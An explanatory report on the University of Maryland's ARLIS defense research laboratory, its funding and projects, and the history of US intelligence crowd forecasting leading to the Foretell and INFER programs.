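# ARLIS at the University of Maryland and the INFER forecasting program

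## The founding of ARLIS and earlier forecasting programs in US intelligence

The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) is a research center at the University of Maryland, College Park. It grew out of a language-research center that changed sponsors in 2018. It works mostly for the US Department of Defense (since 2025 also called the Department of War) and the intelligence agencies, on problems that involve both people and technology, such as how analysts work with AI systems or how foreign propaganda spreads. From January 2022 to early 2024, ARLIS and the company Cultivate Labs ran INFER, a public website where forecasters put probabilities on future events for government readers. INFER followed a decade in which US intelligence funded crowd forecasting and got accurate forecasts but made little use of them.

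### What a University Affiliated Research Center is

ARLIS is a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC), a university laboratory with which the Department of Defense keeps a long-term relationship to maintain skills the department needs. There are 15 UARCs, according to the department's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*. The oldest, at Johns Hopkins, dates to 1942, but the department did not make UARCs a formal category until 1996.

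Many universities receive Pentagon money without becoming UARCs, because the designation depends on how the money is awarded. Federal agencies normally have to invite competing bids, but a clause of procurement law lets the Pentagon award work directly to a university to create or keep an essential research capability. The Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) requires a UARC to receive more than $6 million a year on average through that clause. UARCs set up before fiscal year 2010 kept an older threshold of $2 million. A laboratory that receives larger sums without competition under another legal authority does not qualify as a UARC.

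Only the under secretary for research and engineering can establish, transfer or close a UARC. An office that wants one must show a significant need, a plan for the first five years of funding, and no substantial overlap with an existing UARC. It normally has to choose the university by competition, unless a university already has a long record of such defense work and no comparable rival. The office then becomes the primary sponsor. It sets the laboratory's "core competencies", the fields in which other parts of the department may send it work directly, and reviews the arrangement about every five years, when the main contract comes up for renewal.

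In return, the laboratory accepts restrictions. Its staff may see government plans and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not, so the Department of Defense requires a conflict-of-interest policy for the organization and its staff. A UARC may compete for science and technology work if its contract allows. It generally may not bid against industry for development or production work that draws on expertise funded by its direct awards. If it opens its capabilities to one company, it must open them equally to all, a duty that commercial contractors do not have toward their rivals. University departments with defense grants do not have this kind of standing relationship with a sponsor.

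UARCs most closely resemble federally funded research and development centers, which are independent nonprofits under long-term government contracts. RAND, where INFER later moved, operates three of the ten centers that the Defense Department supports. Congress sets a yearly cap on staffing at the department's centers.

### From language center to intelligence laboratory

Before ARLIS, Maryland's UARC was the Center for the Advanced Study of Language (CASL), which dated from 2003. In 2018 the UARC got a new government sponsor, mission and name, according to *Regli named interim executive director of ARLIS* (2018), a notice from Maryland's Institute for Systems Research, whose director was taking over the laboratory. The new sponsor was the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security.

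ARLIS took its name and mission in 2018, but the UARC itself is older. In ARLIS's *Inaugural Report 2020* (2020), William Regli, the incoming director, called the first two years a "transition" for an existing UARC. The Department of Defense dates ARLIS to 2017 in its list of centers, possibly because the changeover began then. Steve Fetter, a Maryland dean, had been acting director of the UARC since June of that year. The language work continued under ARLIS, which was still curating language datasets in 2020 and in 2025 absorbed another Maryland unit, the National Foreign Language Center, with ten faculty and two staff.

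Regli came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-shot research, where he had led the Defense Sciences Office. He started at ARLIS as interim director in December 2018 and stepped down in 2023. ARLIS then named Craig Lawrence interim director. In June 2024 the university hired John Beieler, until then the chief AI officer of the US intelligence community, as executive director (University of Maryland, *John Beieler Named Executive Director of UMD’s Applied Research Laboratory*, 2024). Beieler was still in charge when ARLIS published its latest annual report in March 2026.

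On December 2, 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks officially opened ARLIS in College Park, calling it "the only UARC focused on the intelligence and security communities", according to the Department of Defense's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence, Security Launches at University of Maryland* (2021). By then the laboratory had been running for three years and had 128,000 square feet of secure workspace.

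ARLIS (2024) reported that its staff passed 200 in 2024, ten percent more than the year before, and that about a quarter held doctorates. The figures in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) add up to 248 people. That total seems to include students, since the 62 people the report lists as new to the university match the year's intake of seven staff, 22 faculty and 33 students.

### The $500 million ceiling and the money received

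In May 2024 the Pentagon renewed the laboratory's main contract with a ceiling of $500 million. The contract ran for one year plus four optional years, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Awarded New Contract Worth Up to $500 Million* (2024). It was the largest contract the university had ever received, with a ceiling more than double that of the previous contract and over five times that of the original.

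The contract is an indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity contract, which fixes the terms and the maximum value. The government spends money under it only when an office places a task order for a particular piece of work, which any Defense Department contracting officer may do. The government then pays the laboratory's costs plus a fixed fee. ARLIS therefore depends on finding customers, and it says it has worked with about 100 agencies, program offices and private organizations since 2018.

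What has come in is a good deal less than the headline number.

| Period | Amount | What ARLIS was counting |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2018 | $2 million | Revenue from awards and contracts |
| Fiscal 2019 | $15 million | Revenue from awards and contracts |
| Fiscal 2020 | $54 million | Revenue from awards and contracts |
| June to December 2024 | Just under $50 million | Awards under the new contract |
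| 2025 | $62 million | $37 million from nine new contracts, $25 million more for existing work |
| 2018 to 2025, total | Over $360 million | Obligated, meaning legally committed by the government |
| 2018 to 2025, total | About $445 million | Awarded |

These measures are not interchangeable. ARLIS described the same $54 million as both its revenue for fiscal 2020 and its new awards that year, although an award can pay for several years of work. Spending is lower still, and the scale on ARLIS's chart of yearly research expenditures for 2019 to 2024 goes up to only $60 million.

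At the end of 2024, ARLIS expected to reach the full $500 million within five years, which would take $100 million a year. Even if all 2025 funding came through the new contract, which is unlikely, the total after 19 months would be about $112 million, compared with $158 million at an even pace. The laboratory has grown a great deal since 2018 but does not yet bring in $100 million a year.

### Prediction markets and prediction polls

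Crowd forecasting means collecting probability estimates of a future event from many people and combining them into one. One way to do this is a prediction market, in which participants trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date. If it sells for 60 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at roughly 60 percent.

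Participants in a prediction poll each state a probability instead of trading, and an algorithm combines their answers, sometimes giving more weight to people with a good record. Polls are easier to take part in than prediction markets because participants don't have to work out how to move a price.

The Pentagon first tried a prediction market in 2003, when DARPA launched the Policy Analysis Market. DARPA closed it the same year after a controversy about people betting on national security (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, 2022). The next serious attempts came in 2010 from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the intelligence agencies.

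IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on the government's classified network. Only employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could join, and they traded in points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. According to a January 2018 talk, the market had drawn an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, an average of about 44 each. It ran for two more years.

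A 2018 comparison by Stastny and Lehner found the market's forecasts more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official, interviewed for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), guessed that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market.

The market also never had a permanent home. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, took it on for a while, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside the agency's research mandate, and the funding expired in 2020.

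IARPA's other project of 2010 was a tournament for prediction polls, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE). Several research teams competed until 2015 to produce the best forecasts from a crowd. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its participants were members of the public without access to classified information. The project trained them to correct for common biases and to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), and it put them in teams. It also gave more weight to the answers of the most accurate participants, whom it called superforecasters.

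Ciocca and colleagues report that the project beat the classified market by 25 to 30 percent, but their figure comes from an interview with Tetlock, who was not a neutral source. ACE had even less visible influence on intelligence reports than the market did. Some analysts received the project's training module, but none of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include poll results in a finished report.

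Jason Matheny connects these programs to the later ones. He presented ACE to prospective bidders in 2010 and later directed IARPA. He then founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which started the forecasting pilot that became INFER. By 2020 he was also on ARLIS's board of outside advisers.

### Why the agencies did not use the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues set out to explain this neglect. Between June 2021 and May 2022, they held 25 structured interviews with people who had produced or read intelligence and knew the earlier programs firsthand. The median interviewee had spent 12 years in government, and interviewees' jobs had ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The researchers started with five possible explanations and checked each interview against all of them, so one interview could count toward several. The three researchers each coded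 every interview separately, then resolved their differences through discussion.

| Explanation | Share of the 25 interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers do not find numerical probabilities useful |
| Doubts about efficacy | 48% | Analysts and readers do not know the track record |
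| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time for a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust a method they cannot follow |

The bureaucratic complaints were partly about unclear ownership. One interviewee said, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Some also suspected that analysts saw the forecasts as a threat. A market gives a junior analyst's view the same standing as a senior analyst's and records who was wrong.

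A better website would do less to address the complaint about interest. One interviewee argued that most big foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. Another thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". If they were right, more evidence of accuracy would not have changed much. Most of those who raised the problem still thought it could be solved if a senior official asked for the forecasts and had money to spend on them. Analysts would then have a reason to supply them.

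The 25 interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts in forecasting projects and from referrals, so they probably do not represent intelligence staff in general. With so few people, one changed answer moves a result by four percentage points, and the gaps between the top three explanations are only one or two interviewees each. The interviews also record what people believed caused the neglect, which may not be what actually caused it.

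Another difficulty is that the key question was how to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage, so the researchers often had to infer an obstacle from a proposed remedy. For example, they coded "find a champion" as reporting a lack of interest. In addition, Horowitz directed Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania center that had backed the creation of a new government platform. Still, it is hard to attribute the drop from 48 to 8 percent to any of this. Few people who knew the tools thought the obstacle was that they were too hard to use or understand.

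The interviewers also asked what a future platform should look like. Of the 18 people who gave a view on classification, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both a classified and an unclassified one, and three wanted to keep everything classified. Ten people said the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should own the platform, and eight said the National Intelligence Council should. The council had announced in the fall of 2021 that it would try crowd forecasting again, and INFER opened to the public in January 2022, while the interviews were still going on.

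## ARLIS research on AI, influence operations and insider risk, 2018 to 2026

INFER was an unusual project for ARLIS because the public could take part. Some of the laboratory's other work is classified, so outsiders cannot judge it. For unclassified projects, the only account is often ARLIS's own, and ARLIS has published far more about what its researchers built than about how well it worked.

### Divisions and mission areas

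ARLIS groups its researchers by skill into divisions that match its core competencies. It groups its projects by the customer's problem, which it calls a "mission area". A psychologist in one division might work on insider risk, influence operations or both.

By its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), ARLIS had three competencies: human and social systems, intelligent human-machine systems, and advanced computing and emerging technology. These were still its three divisions in 2024. Its mission areas have changed more, from six in 2020 to four in 2024 and ten in 2025.

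| Subject | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human performance | AI and autonomy for performance augmentation | Command and control, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | The 2024 area, plus human performance and readiness |
| Influence and public information | Cognitive security | Cognitive security | Information warfare; open-source intelligence |
| Insider risk | Modeling and mitigating insider risk | Modeling and mitigating insider risk | Counterintelligence for strategic competition |
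| Supply chains | Acquisition and industrial security | Acquisition and industrial security | Acquisition and industrial security |
| Crowd forecasting | Augmenting collective intelligence | None | None |
| Language | Language and culture | None | National Foreign Language Center |
| Quantum technology | None | None, but a separate program | Quantum information science |
| Analysis and modernization | None | None | Analytic insights; modernizing and transforming for adaptive resilience |

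Some of these changes are little more than new names. ARLIS still works on insider risk but now files it under counterintelligence. The removal of the collective intelligence heading looks more substantial. In 2020 ARLIS was preparing a forecasting tool for cleared experts under that heading. By the end of 2024, INFER had moved to RAND and ARLIS had no mission area for crowd forecasting.

Quantum technology had no mission area at ARLIS in 2020 but had its own division in 2025. ARLIS's latest annual count includes four divisions, quantum among them, although its *Overview* (2026) lists three areas of expertise, with quantum and language as separate centers.

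### Testing AI where people use it

Human-AI teaming is the design and testing of work shared between people and AI systems. In *There is No “AI” in Teams*, Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021) drew on several disciplines to develop a framework for AIs that work inside human teams. But most of the AI work that ARLIS describes is testing.

ARLIS did some conventional testing for two DARPA programs on experimental computer hardware. It helped choose the datasets, ran the benchmarks and compared the results. But a commander can't tell from a good benchmark score whether a system will help. A model can label images accurately and still slow an analyst down if it raises alerts at the wrong moment or someone has to check everything it produces.

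ARLIS therefore tries to measure the whole job. For the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and other customers, it built a data pipeline to test systems for joint command across the armed services. In the method ARLIS described in 2024, researchers first map how people do a task and choose measures that matter for it. The pipeline then collects the logs that planning and intelligence software already produces and uses them to calculate how well the software performed and how it affected the operation.

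If a program keeps no useful logs, ARLIS builds tools to record what the system and its users do. The researchers also turn the mapped workflow into a knowledge graph, a searchable network of people, tools and procedures. They can combine the graph with test data to simulate operations. In 2025 they did similar work on ADVANA, a Defense Department data platform, and ARLIS reported giving the Joint Staff reusable evaluation tools.

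Logs are easy to collect and come from real use, which is a big advantage over a laboratory exercise. But a log might record that an analyst finished a report in 40 minutes with an AI assistant, and not how long the same analyst would have needed without it. Measuring that difference requires a comparison, ideally one that randomly assigns people to work with or without the tool. ARLIS's annual reports for 2020, 2024 and 2025 contain no results of this kind, and no figure for how much any AI system improved an analyst's work. ARLIS's customers may have such results.

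ARLIS is also paying for a study of trust, which it runs with Arizona State University through INSURE, its university consortium. According to ARLIS's *Advancing Trust in Human-Machine Systems*, the researchers hope to validate MASTOPIA, a testbed that measures the "trustability" of AI systems and how people's trust in them depends on the context. The study is one of three small projects that ARLIS started in 2024 and expected to continue through 2026. Even a valid trust score would not settle whether an agency should buy a system, because people can trust software that is wrong and do worse with it than they would alone.

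ARLIS wrote the Vendor Capability Assessment Framework, a standard way for agencies that buy commercial software to rate tools that collect and analyze public information. ARLIS reported that defense and intelligence programs were already using it, but there is no outside confirmation. Most of its AI projects don't seem to have got that far.

### AI for declassification reviewers

ARLIS has published more detail about its declassification project than about its other AI projects. Government reviewers have to check old classified records before the public can see them, and the volume of electronic records is growing much faster than the staff. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees the classification system for the president. In ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), agencies' declassification staff add up to the equivalent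 of 1,384 full-time employees.

The Defense Department paid ARLIS to study how far automation could help, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's announcement of a workshop with an ARLIS engineer (NPEC, 2023). The researchers interviewed and surveyed reviewers and diagrammed each step of their work. ARLIS blamed the paperwork for burnout and high turnover.

In slides for a public meeting in June 2024, ARLIS (2024) proposed a separate model for each exemption, meaning each rule that lets an agency keep something secret. One exemption might need software that recognizes the names of countries, plus a list of keywords. If that model makes mistakes, engineers can fix it without changing the others. ARLIS argued against using one large model for the whole decision because such a model cannot explain its answers, and engineers would have to replace all of it if it were wrong.

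A document would go through several checks:

1. Software looks for classification markings, including those on single paragraphs, and pulls out documents that reviewers must withhold.
2. It looks for information that belongs to another agency, which has to review it, and for nuclear or intelligence secrets that nobody marked.
3. It applies the simplest exemptions automatically, such as those that depend on a single word.
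4. For exemptions that depend on context, it gathers the relevant passages and a human decides.

ARLIS demonstrated the exemption search on unclassified text about the Vietnam War. One filter highlighted Agent Orange and napalm, and another highlighted references to neutral countries. When a reviewer moved the cursor over a highlighted phrase, the program showed the reason for the highlight.

This design makes sense for reviewers who have to justify their decisions. But a filter can be wrong even when its reasons are clear, and the slides include no accuracy figures or estimate of the time saved. ARLIS planned more user testing, and tests on larger collections, in a phase that ran to June 2026.

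The State Department has published more about its results. It trained a model on reviewers' past decisions about diplomatic cables. As ARLIS described it, a cable that scores above 0.9 stays secret, one that scores below 0.1 can be released, and one in between gets further review. Eric Stein, a State Department official, put the model's accuracy at 97 percent in a pilot on cables from 1997, according to ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot*.

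By June 2024 the department had put 450,000 cables through the process. A 3 percent error rate at that volume would mean errors on 13,500 cables, though Stein said some of the pilot's errors did not involve the review decision. ARLIS suggested combining the two approaches so that reviewers could use ARLIS's models to see why a cable might be sensitive.

In its report to the president, ISOO wrote one sentence about ARLIS, noting that ARLIS representatives had presented an overview of their method at the June 2024 meeting. ARLIS overstated this recognition when it wrote that the report had highlighted the method as a model for modernization. According to ARLIS, the board that held the meeting also described the project in letters to President Biden and Congress.

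### Simulating an audience for influence operations

ARLIS uses the term "cognitive security" for work on protecting people's judgment and decisions from hostile influence. In 2020 it began building a "proving ground" for this work, which would combine experiments on people with simulations and real data. The product ARLIS now describes most fully is the Information Competition Simulator, which lets military staff practice messaging on a virtual population.

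They have few other ways to practice. The Army can fire live ammunition on a range, but it can't practice propaganda on a foreign city. War games often use judges instead. In RAND's *The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame*, for example, a panel of experts decides whether the players' actions succeed, with dice adding some chance. The experts can draw on their experience, but players can't learn from a dice roll why a message failed.

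ARLIS replaces the dice and the scripted outcomes with simulated people. Its researchers model a specific population from social, cultural and psychological data, including how people get information and whom they interact with. A trainee releases a message, and the simulated people respond to it and to one another. The trainee gets detailed feedback and can try again, hundreds of times if necessary. ARLIS also offers commanders estimates of public sentiment and of how an adversary would respond, and claims the simulator can show how stories spread from one media channel to another.

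ARLIS reported in 2024 that it had run tailored simulations for combatant commands and defense agencies, and had shown the system at a special operations exercise. ARLIS's *Revolutionizing Military Training* gives the most specific account of a user, III Armored Corps. The corps's intelligence staff saw a demonstration during an Army exercise and invited the researchers to Fort Cavazos, Texas. The staff wanted to know whether the simulator could help them judge an enemy's will to fight.

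ARLIS built a module for this from social science research and case studies. It includes 58 factors that influence whether someone fights or surrenders. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Sean Bernabe, said that a tool of this kind "would fundamentally change" how training exercises represent information operations. At the time, ARLIS had not yet fully tested the module, which the corps planned to use in an upcoming exercise.

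A demonstration and a general's interest are evidence of demand for the simulator, but they don't show that the simulated people behave like real ones. ARLIS's public accounts of the simulator include no comparison between its predictions and a real population's response to a real campaign. For ordinary messaging, researchers could test this by feeding in a past campaign and comparing the simulator's prediction with what happened.

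The will to fight is harder to simulate. ARLIS points out that there has never been a practical or ethical way to test what motivates people to fight. This is a good reason to want a simulation, but it also makes this one's accuracy doubtful. If the model is wrong, trainees may get very good at persuading it without getting better at persuading people.

Language models could make this problem worse because they can write a plausible reply for almost any kind of person, and users could easily mistake that reply for an accurate one. In 2025 ARLIS was developing ways to use these models to generate synthetic populations for the Pentagon's research and engineering office. ARLIS wants the method to be scientifically grounded and repeatable, but reported no test results.

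ARLIS has also studied real audiences, in a project on how emotions affect the resharing of social and political posts in Poland and Lithuania. The Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative funded the work. In 2020 the researchers were labeling samples of more than 1,000 public Facebook posts and 300 YouTube videos from each country by topic and emotion. One of the emotions was kama muta, the warm feeling people get from something endearing. The researchers were also using software to analyze language from 2015 to 2020.

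The researchers, including Susannah Paletz and Ewa Golonka, also devised a measure of cuteness and analyzed over 4,000 posts, according to ARLIS. This kind of study has the advantage of looking at what people actually shared, but it can't show on its own that the emotion made them share it, since emotional posts are often about subjects people already care about.

ARLIS has become more open about the offensive side of this work. Its goals in 2020 were mainly defensive, such as designing online systems that are harder to manipulate, although it also did research for US information operations. By 2026, the aims in ARLIS's *Operational Innovation & Information* included helping the government "confound, confuse, disrupt, and defeat adversaries". ARLIS also leads the Phoenix Challenge, a series of information operations events, for the Pentagon's policy office, according to the Information Professionals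 Association's *Phoenix Challenge in London Was a Great Success!* (2023).

### Insider risk, secure facilities and clearances

Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorized access harms the organization, on purpose or by mistake. ARLIS deliberately chose this term over the usual one, "insider threat". In 2020 it argued that "insider threat" leads agencies to divide people into threats and non-threats and to look for bad individuals. Yet agencies need the help of the staff they are treating as possible threats. ARLIS preferred to estimate degrees of risk, which depend on the organization as well as the person and almost never fall to zero.

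ARLIS applied some of this thinking to the Defense Department's training on foreign spying, which teaches staff what to look out for and how to report it. The department's intelligence and security office, ARLIS's main sponsor, asked for help with the program. Researchers reviewed the training and the department's communications, and ran extensive surveys. They found gaps in awareness and reporting, and recommended better messages, more effort to win the audience's support, and more skillful people to deliver the messages.

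The project ended in 2024, and ARLIS reported that the department had adopted "several key recommendations". It did not name them or give any survey results, and it described the benefits as expected, not measured. Comparing the number of reports before and after the changes would be a first step in measuring the benefits, but only if someone also checked how many reports were useful, because a campaign that makes people nervous can easily produce more false alarms.

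ARLIS also worked with the same Pentagon office and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to create the Global Counter Insider Threat Professional certification, for people who manage insider risk in government or private companies. The program formally launched in 2024. Its developers validated the exam with a job task analysis, a study of what people in the job have to do. That is good evidence that the exam covers relevant skills. It is hard to measure whether certified staff prevent more harm, because serious cases are rare.

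ARLIS is also developing a testbed for commercial Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the rooms required for work on the most sensitive intelligence. Agencies and small firms could rent these SCIFs when they need them. A new SCIF can take years to set up, and small companies with useful technology often can't wait that long.

Shared rooms bring new security problems because several organizations use the space and divide the responsibility for it. The testbed lets researchers test monitoring technology without rebuilding a working facility each time. In 2024 ARLIS still described rentable facilities as a goal.

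There is little public evidence that ARLIS has worked on security clearances themselves. ARLIS's *2021 Spring Program Review* (2021) listed "vetting" among its mission areas, but the 2020, 2024 and 2025 annual reports describe no project on vetting personnel. The government has been changing its background checks under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which includes replacing a new investigation every few years with automated checks, known as continuous vetting. ISOO's description of new standards for investigators under the reform did not mention ARLIS. ARLIS may have contributed through unpublished work.

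### The student research program

ARLIS also trains students who might later work for the agencies. Its summer program, Research for Intelligence and Security Challenges (RISC), lasts ten weeks and is mostly virtual. Students work in teams of two to four on a problem from a government office, which supplies realistic data. A faculty member mentors each team. Graduate students from the program worked on the will-to-fight module.

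The program began in 2020 as a pilot under another name, with 18 interns and money from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. One of its projects was to distinguish ships from icebergs in low-resolution satellite images. In 2025 ARLIS chose 88 students from 689 applicants. In 2026 it chose 110 from 803, about 14 percent, for 46 projects that 17 defense and intelligence customers had requested.

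ARLIS says more than 400 participants have received favorable clearance decisions since 2022. It reported that 45 percent of participants go on to UARCs and federally funded research centers, and 15 percent to government intelligence and security agencies, but it did not say how many students these percentages are based on. Students who apply to the program are probably already interested in such careers, so some would have entered them without it.

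## From Foretell to INFER: how the program turned policy questions into forecasts

INFER began at Georgetown University as a pilot called Foretell. The university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, opened Foretell in June 2020 to forecast how technology and security would look in 2025, according to CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020). Cultivate Labs built the website. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters in October 2020, most of them graduate students in relevant fields, and more than 2,000 by the start of 2022.

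### The move to Maryland

On January 31, 2022, Adam Russell, the chief scientist of ARLIS, told these forecasters that they now belonged to a larger program called INFER, short for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (2022), he wrote that ARLIS and Cultivate Labs would run it. Forecasters could keep their old accounts. The bigger change was to the questions, which CSET had picked for Foretell. Russell promised that US government policymakers would define them for INFER.

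Open Philanthropy, a private American grantmaker, funded the program, recommending $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms under Russell's direction. The program planned one platform for the public and another for staff of the US government, its intended customer. Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security* (2021) dates the award to September 2021, four months before the announcement.

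Neither CSET nor ARLIS publicly explained why Foretell left Georgetown. CSET describes it only as a pilot that became part of something larger. The most likely reason is that the pilot needed more government users than a think tank could easily provide. CSET's researchers wrote in 2020 that their method needed more forecasters, metrics and uses to reach its potential, and ARLIS had a standing relationship with defense and intelligence offices. The funder, Open Philanthropy, also knew the project. CSET thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, for input on its 2020 report about Foretell.

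### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Crowds do well on narrow questions that someone can settle within a year or so, but policymakers mostly care about broad ones. Foretell tried to get around this problem. Page (2021) wrote in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* that the big questions "are not directly forecastable" and that a number without context doesn't help much.

Scenario planners write several detailed stories about the future so that officials can prepare for each, but they don't work out which is most likely. *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners would write the scenarios, and forecasters would then answer clusters of short-term questions chosen to give early signs of which scenario was coming true.

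CSET was already trying a simpler version. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) started with two uncertainties: whether US-China tensions would rise and whether the AI industry would boom. It presented scenarios for three of the four combinations and left out the fourth, falling tensions with a declining industry, as unlikely. It then broke each scenario into predictors and found metrics for each predictor. For rising tensions, the metrics were trade, Chinese visas, public opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

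The crowd forecast each metric, and the researchers compared its answer with a projection from past data. They called the difference the trend departure and put it on a common scale:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − historical projection) ÷ confidence interval of the projection

For US-China trade in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the confidence interval of $156 billion gives a departure of 0.9 in the direction of less trade. This division makes a surprise count for more when the past trend was steady. The four tension metrics averaged 0.6. The average would have been 0.8 if trade had received half the weight and airspace a tenth.

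Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. But the largest departure in their results by far, 5.2 for remote software jobs, pointed to the third scenario, in which tensions ease and the AI industry flourishes with a remote workforce. A simple average of the predictors is 0.86 for this scenario and 0.33 for the higher of the other two.

Discounting a jump in remote work during a pandemic may well have been sensible, but that was a judgment about weights, and the crowd had no part in it. Page and colleagues did not calculate totals for the scenarios, and they warned that with so few metrics, a total would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting them.

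In March 2021, when 16 of the metric questions had resolved, CSET reported that the crowd's forecasts had been more accurate than the projections from past data.

### Issue decomposition, step by step

Cultivate Labs developed this approach into what INFER called issue decomposition, drawing on techniques that intelligence analysts already used. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) sets out the parts:

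1. The strategic question is the broad issue a policymaker wants to understand, such as whether the US advantage in AI will grow or shrink.
2. Drivers are the factors that directly push the answer one way or the other. Talent is one example.
3. Sub-drivers divide a driver into smaller parts. Attracting foreign researchers and training domestic ones could both sit under talent. Small decompositions skip this level.
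4. Signals are specific events or figures whose outcomes show which way a driver is moving. Each one becomes a forecast question with a deadline and a source for the answer.
5. Recomposition puts the forecasts back together in a dashboard, a summary report or an index.

The first four steps turn a vague question into something people can forecast and check. The fifth has no fixed formula, and managers, data analysts and subject experts advise on how the forecasts fit together. ARLIS made a more ambitious claim in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to "augment collective intelligence"*, which said that recomposing the results would show the likelihood of each driver and eventually of the strategic outcome.

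### A worked case: US competitiveness in AI

INFER took the six drivers for its AI topic from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. The drivers were strategy, talent, innovation, protection of intellectual property and technology, microelectronics, and associated technologies such as quantum computing and robotics.

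In 2022, INFER asked several questions about talent, such as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the U.S. rank in AI skills penetration in 2022?* (2022). Others covered employers' demand for AI skills and the ethnic makeup of new AI PhDs. On innovation, INFER asked about high-impact journal articles, AI patents, and money raised by new AI companies. The table shows the crowd's last forecast before each question closed and the driver that each question seems to fit best.

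| Driver | Signal | Crowd's final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | US rank in AI skills among LinkedIn members, 2022 | 57% for third place | Fourth or lower, which had 21% |
| Talent | US demand for AI skills at 3.2% or more, December 2022 | 2% for yes | No |
| Talent | Share of new US-resident AI PhDs who were Asian, Black, Hispanic or multiracial | 32% for more than 30% but less than 32% | More than 35%, which had 9% |
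| Innovation | Funds raised by AI companies founded in the past year, June 2022 | 97% for more than $300 million | More than $300 million |
| Innovation | Second-largest publisher of high-impact AI articles, 2022 | 76% for the EU | The EU |
| Intellectual property | US share of AI patents granted worldwide, 2022 | 51% for less than 40% | Still unresolved after INFER moved to RAND |

The answer the crowd rated most likely was right on three of the five resolved questions. Even if it had been right on all five, a policymaker would not have known whether the American lead was growing.

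For the journal articles question, if the EU came second, the US could have come first or third, which are very different results for a question about American competitiveness. The funding question was not limited to American companies. Its 97 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because by the closing day forecasters could see the figure on Crunchbase, the business database INFER used to settle the question.

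The talent signals have other problems. A ranking based on LinkedIn members understates a country's talent if its engineers use other sites. INFER included the PhD question because the commission had argued that a more diverse AI field would strengthen the US advantage. Someone who doubts that argument learns nothing about competitiveness from even an accurate forecast.

### When a good forecast answers the wrong question

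Elementary probability shows what is missing. Let S be the event that the US keeps its lead in AI, and let E be a signal, such as a top-three rank in AI skills. Then:

P(S) = P(S | E) × P(E) + P(S | not E) × P(not E)

P(S | E) means the probability of S if E happens. INFER's crowd supplied P(E), the probability of E. Suppose S is the US keeping its lead and E is the US getting a top-three rank. If analysts think the US has a 61 percent chance of keeping its lead with that rank and 59 percent without it, even a perfect forecast of the rank can't move their estimate by more than two points. And if several signals reflect the same hiring slump, an analyst who adds them up will count the slump several times.

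Sometimes it is unclear even whether a higher number is good or bad. In late 2020 Foretell asked for the value of US chip exports to China in the first half of 2021. The crowd gave only an 11 percent chance to the range that proved correct, more than $5.7 billion. A policymaker with a perfect forecast would still have had to decide whether high exports were good news for American chipmakers or bad news for export controls.

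Foretell's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* describes one way CSET looked for useful signals. CSET interviewed officials, academics and people in industry about the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, asked what they thought mattered, and then had them forecast the resulting metrics. Those who expected the relationship to improve predicted half a billion dollars more in 2024 defense contracts for the five biggest technology companies than those who did not.

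Contracts are therefore a good signal for this dispute, because optimists and pessimists expect different numbers, so the outcome can help settle it. However, the method shows only which signals experts believe are informative, and the experts could all be wrong.

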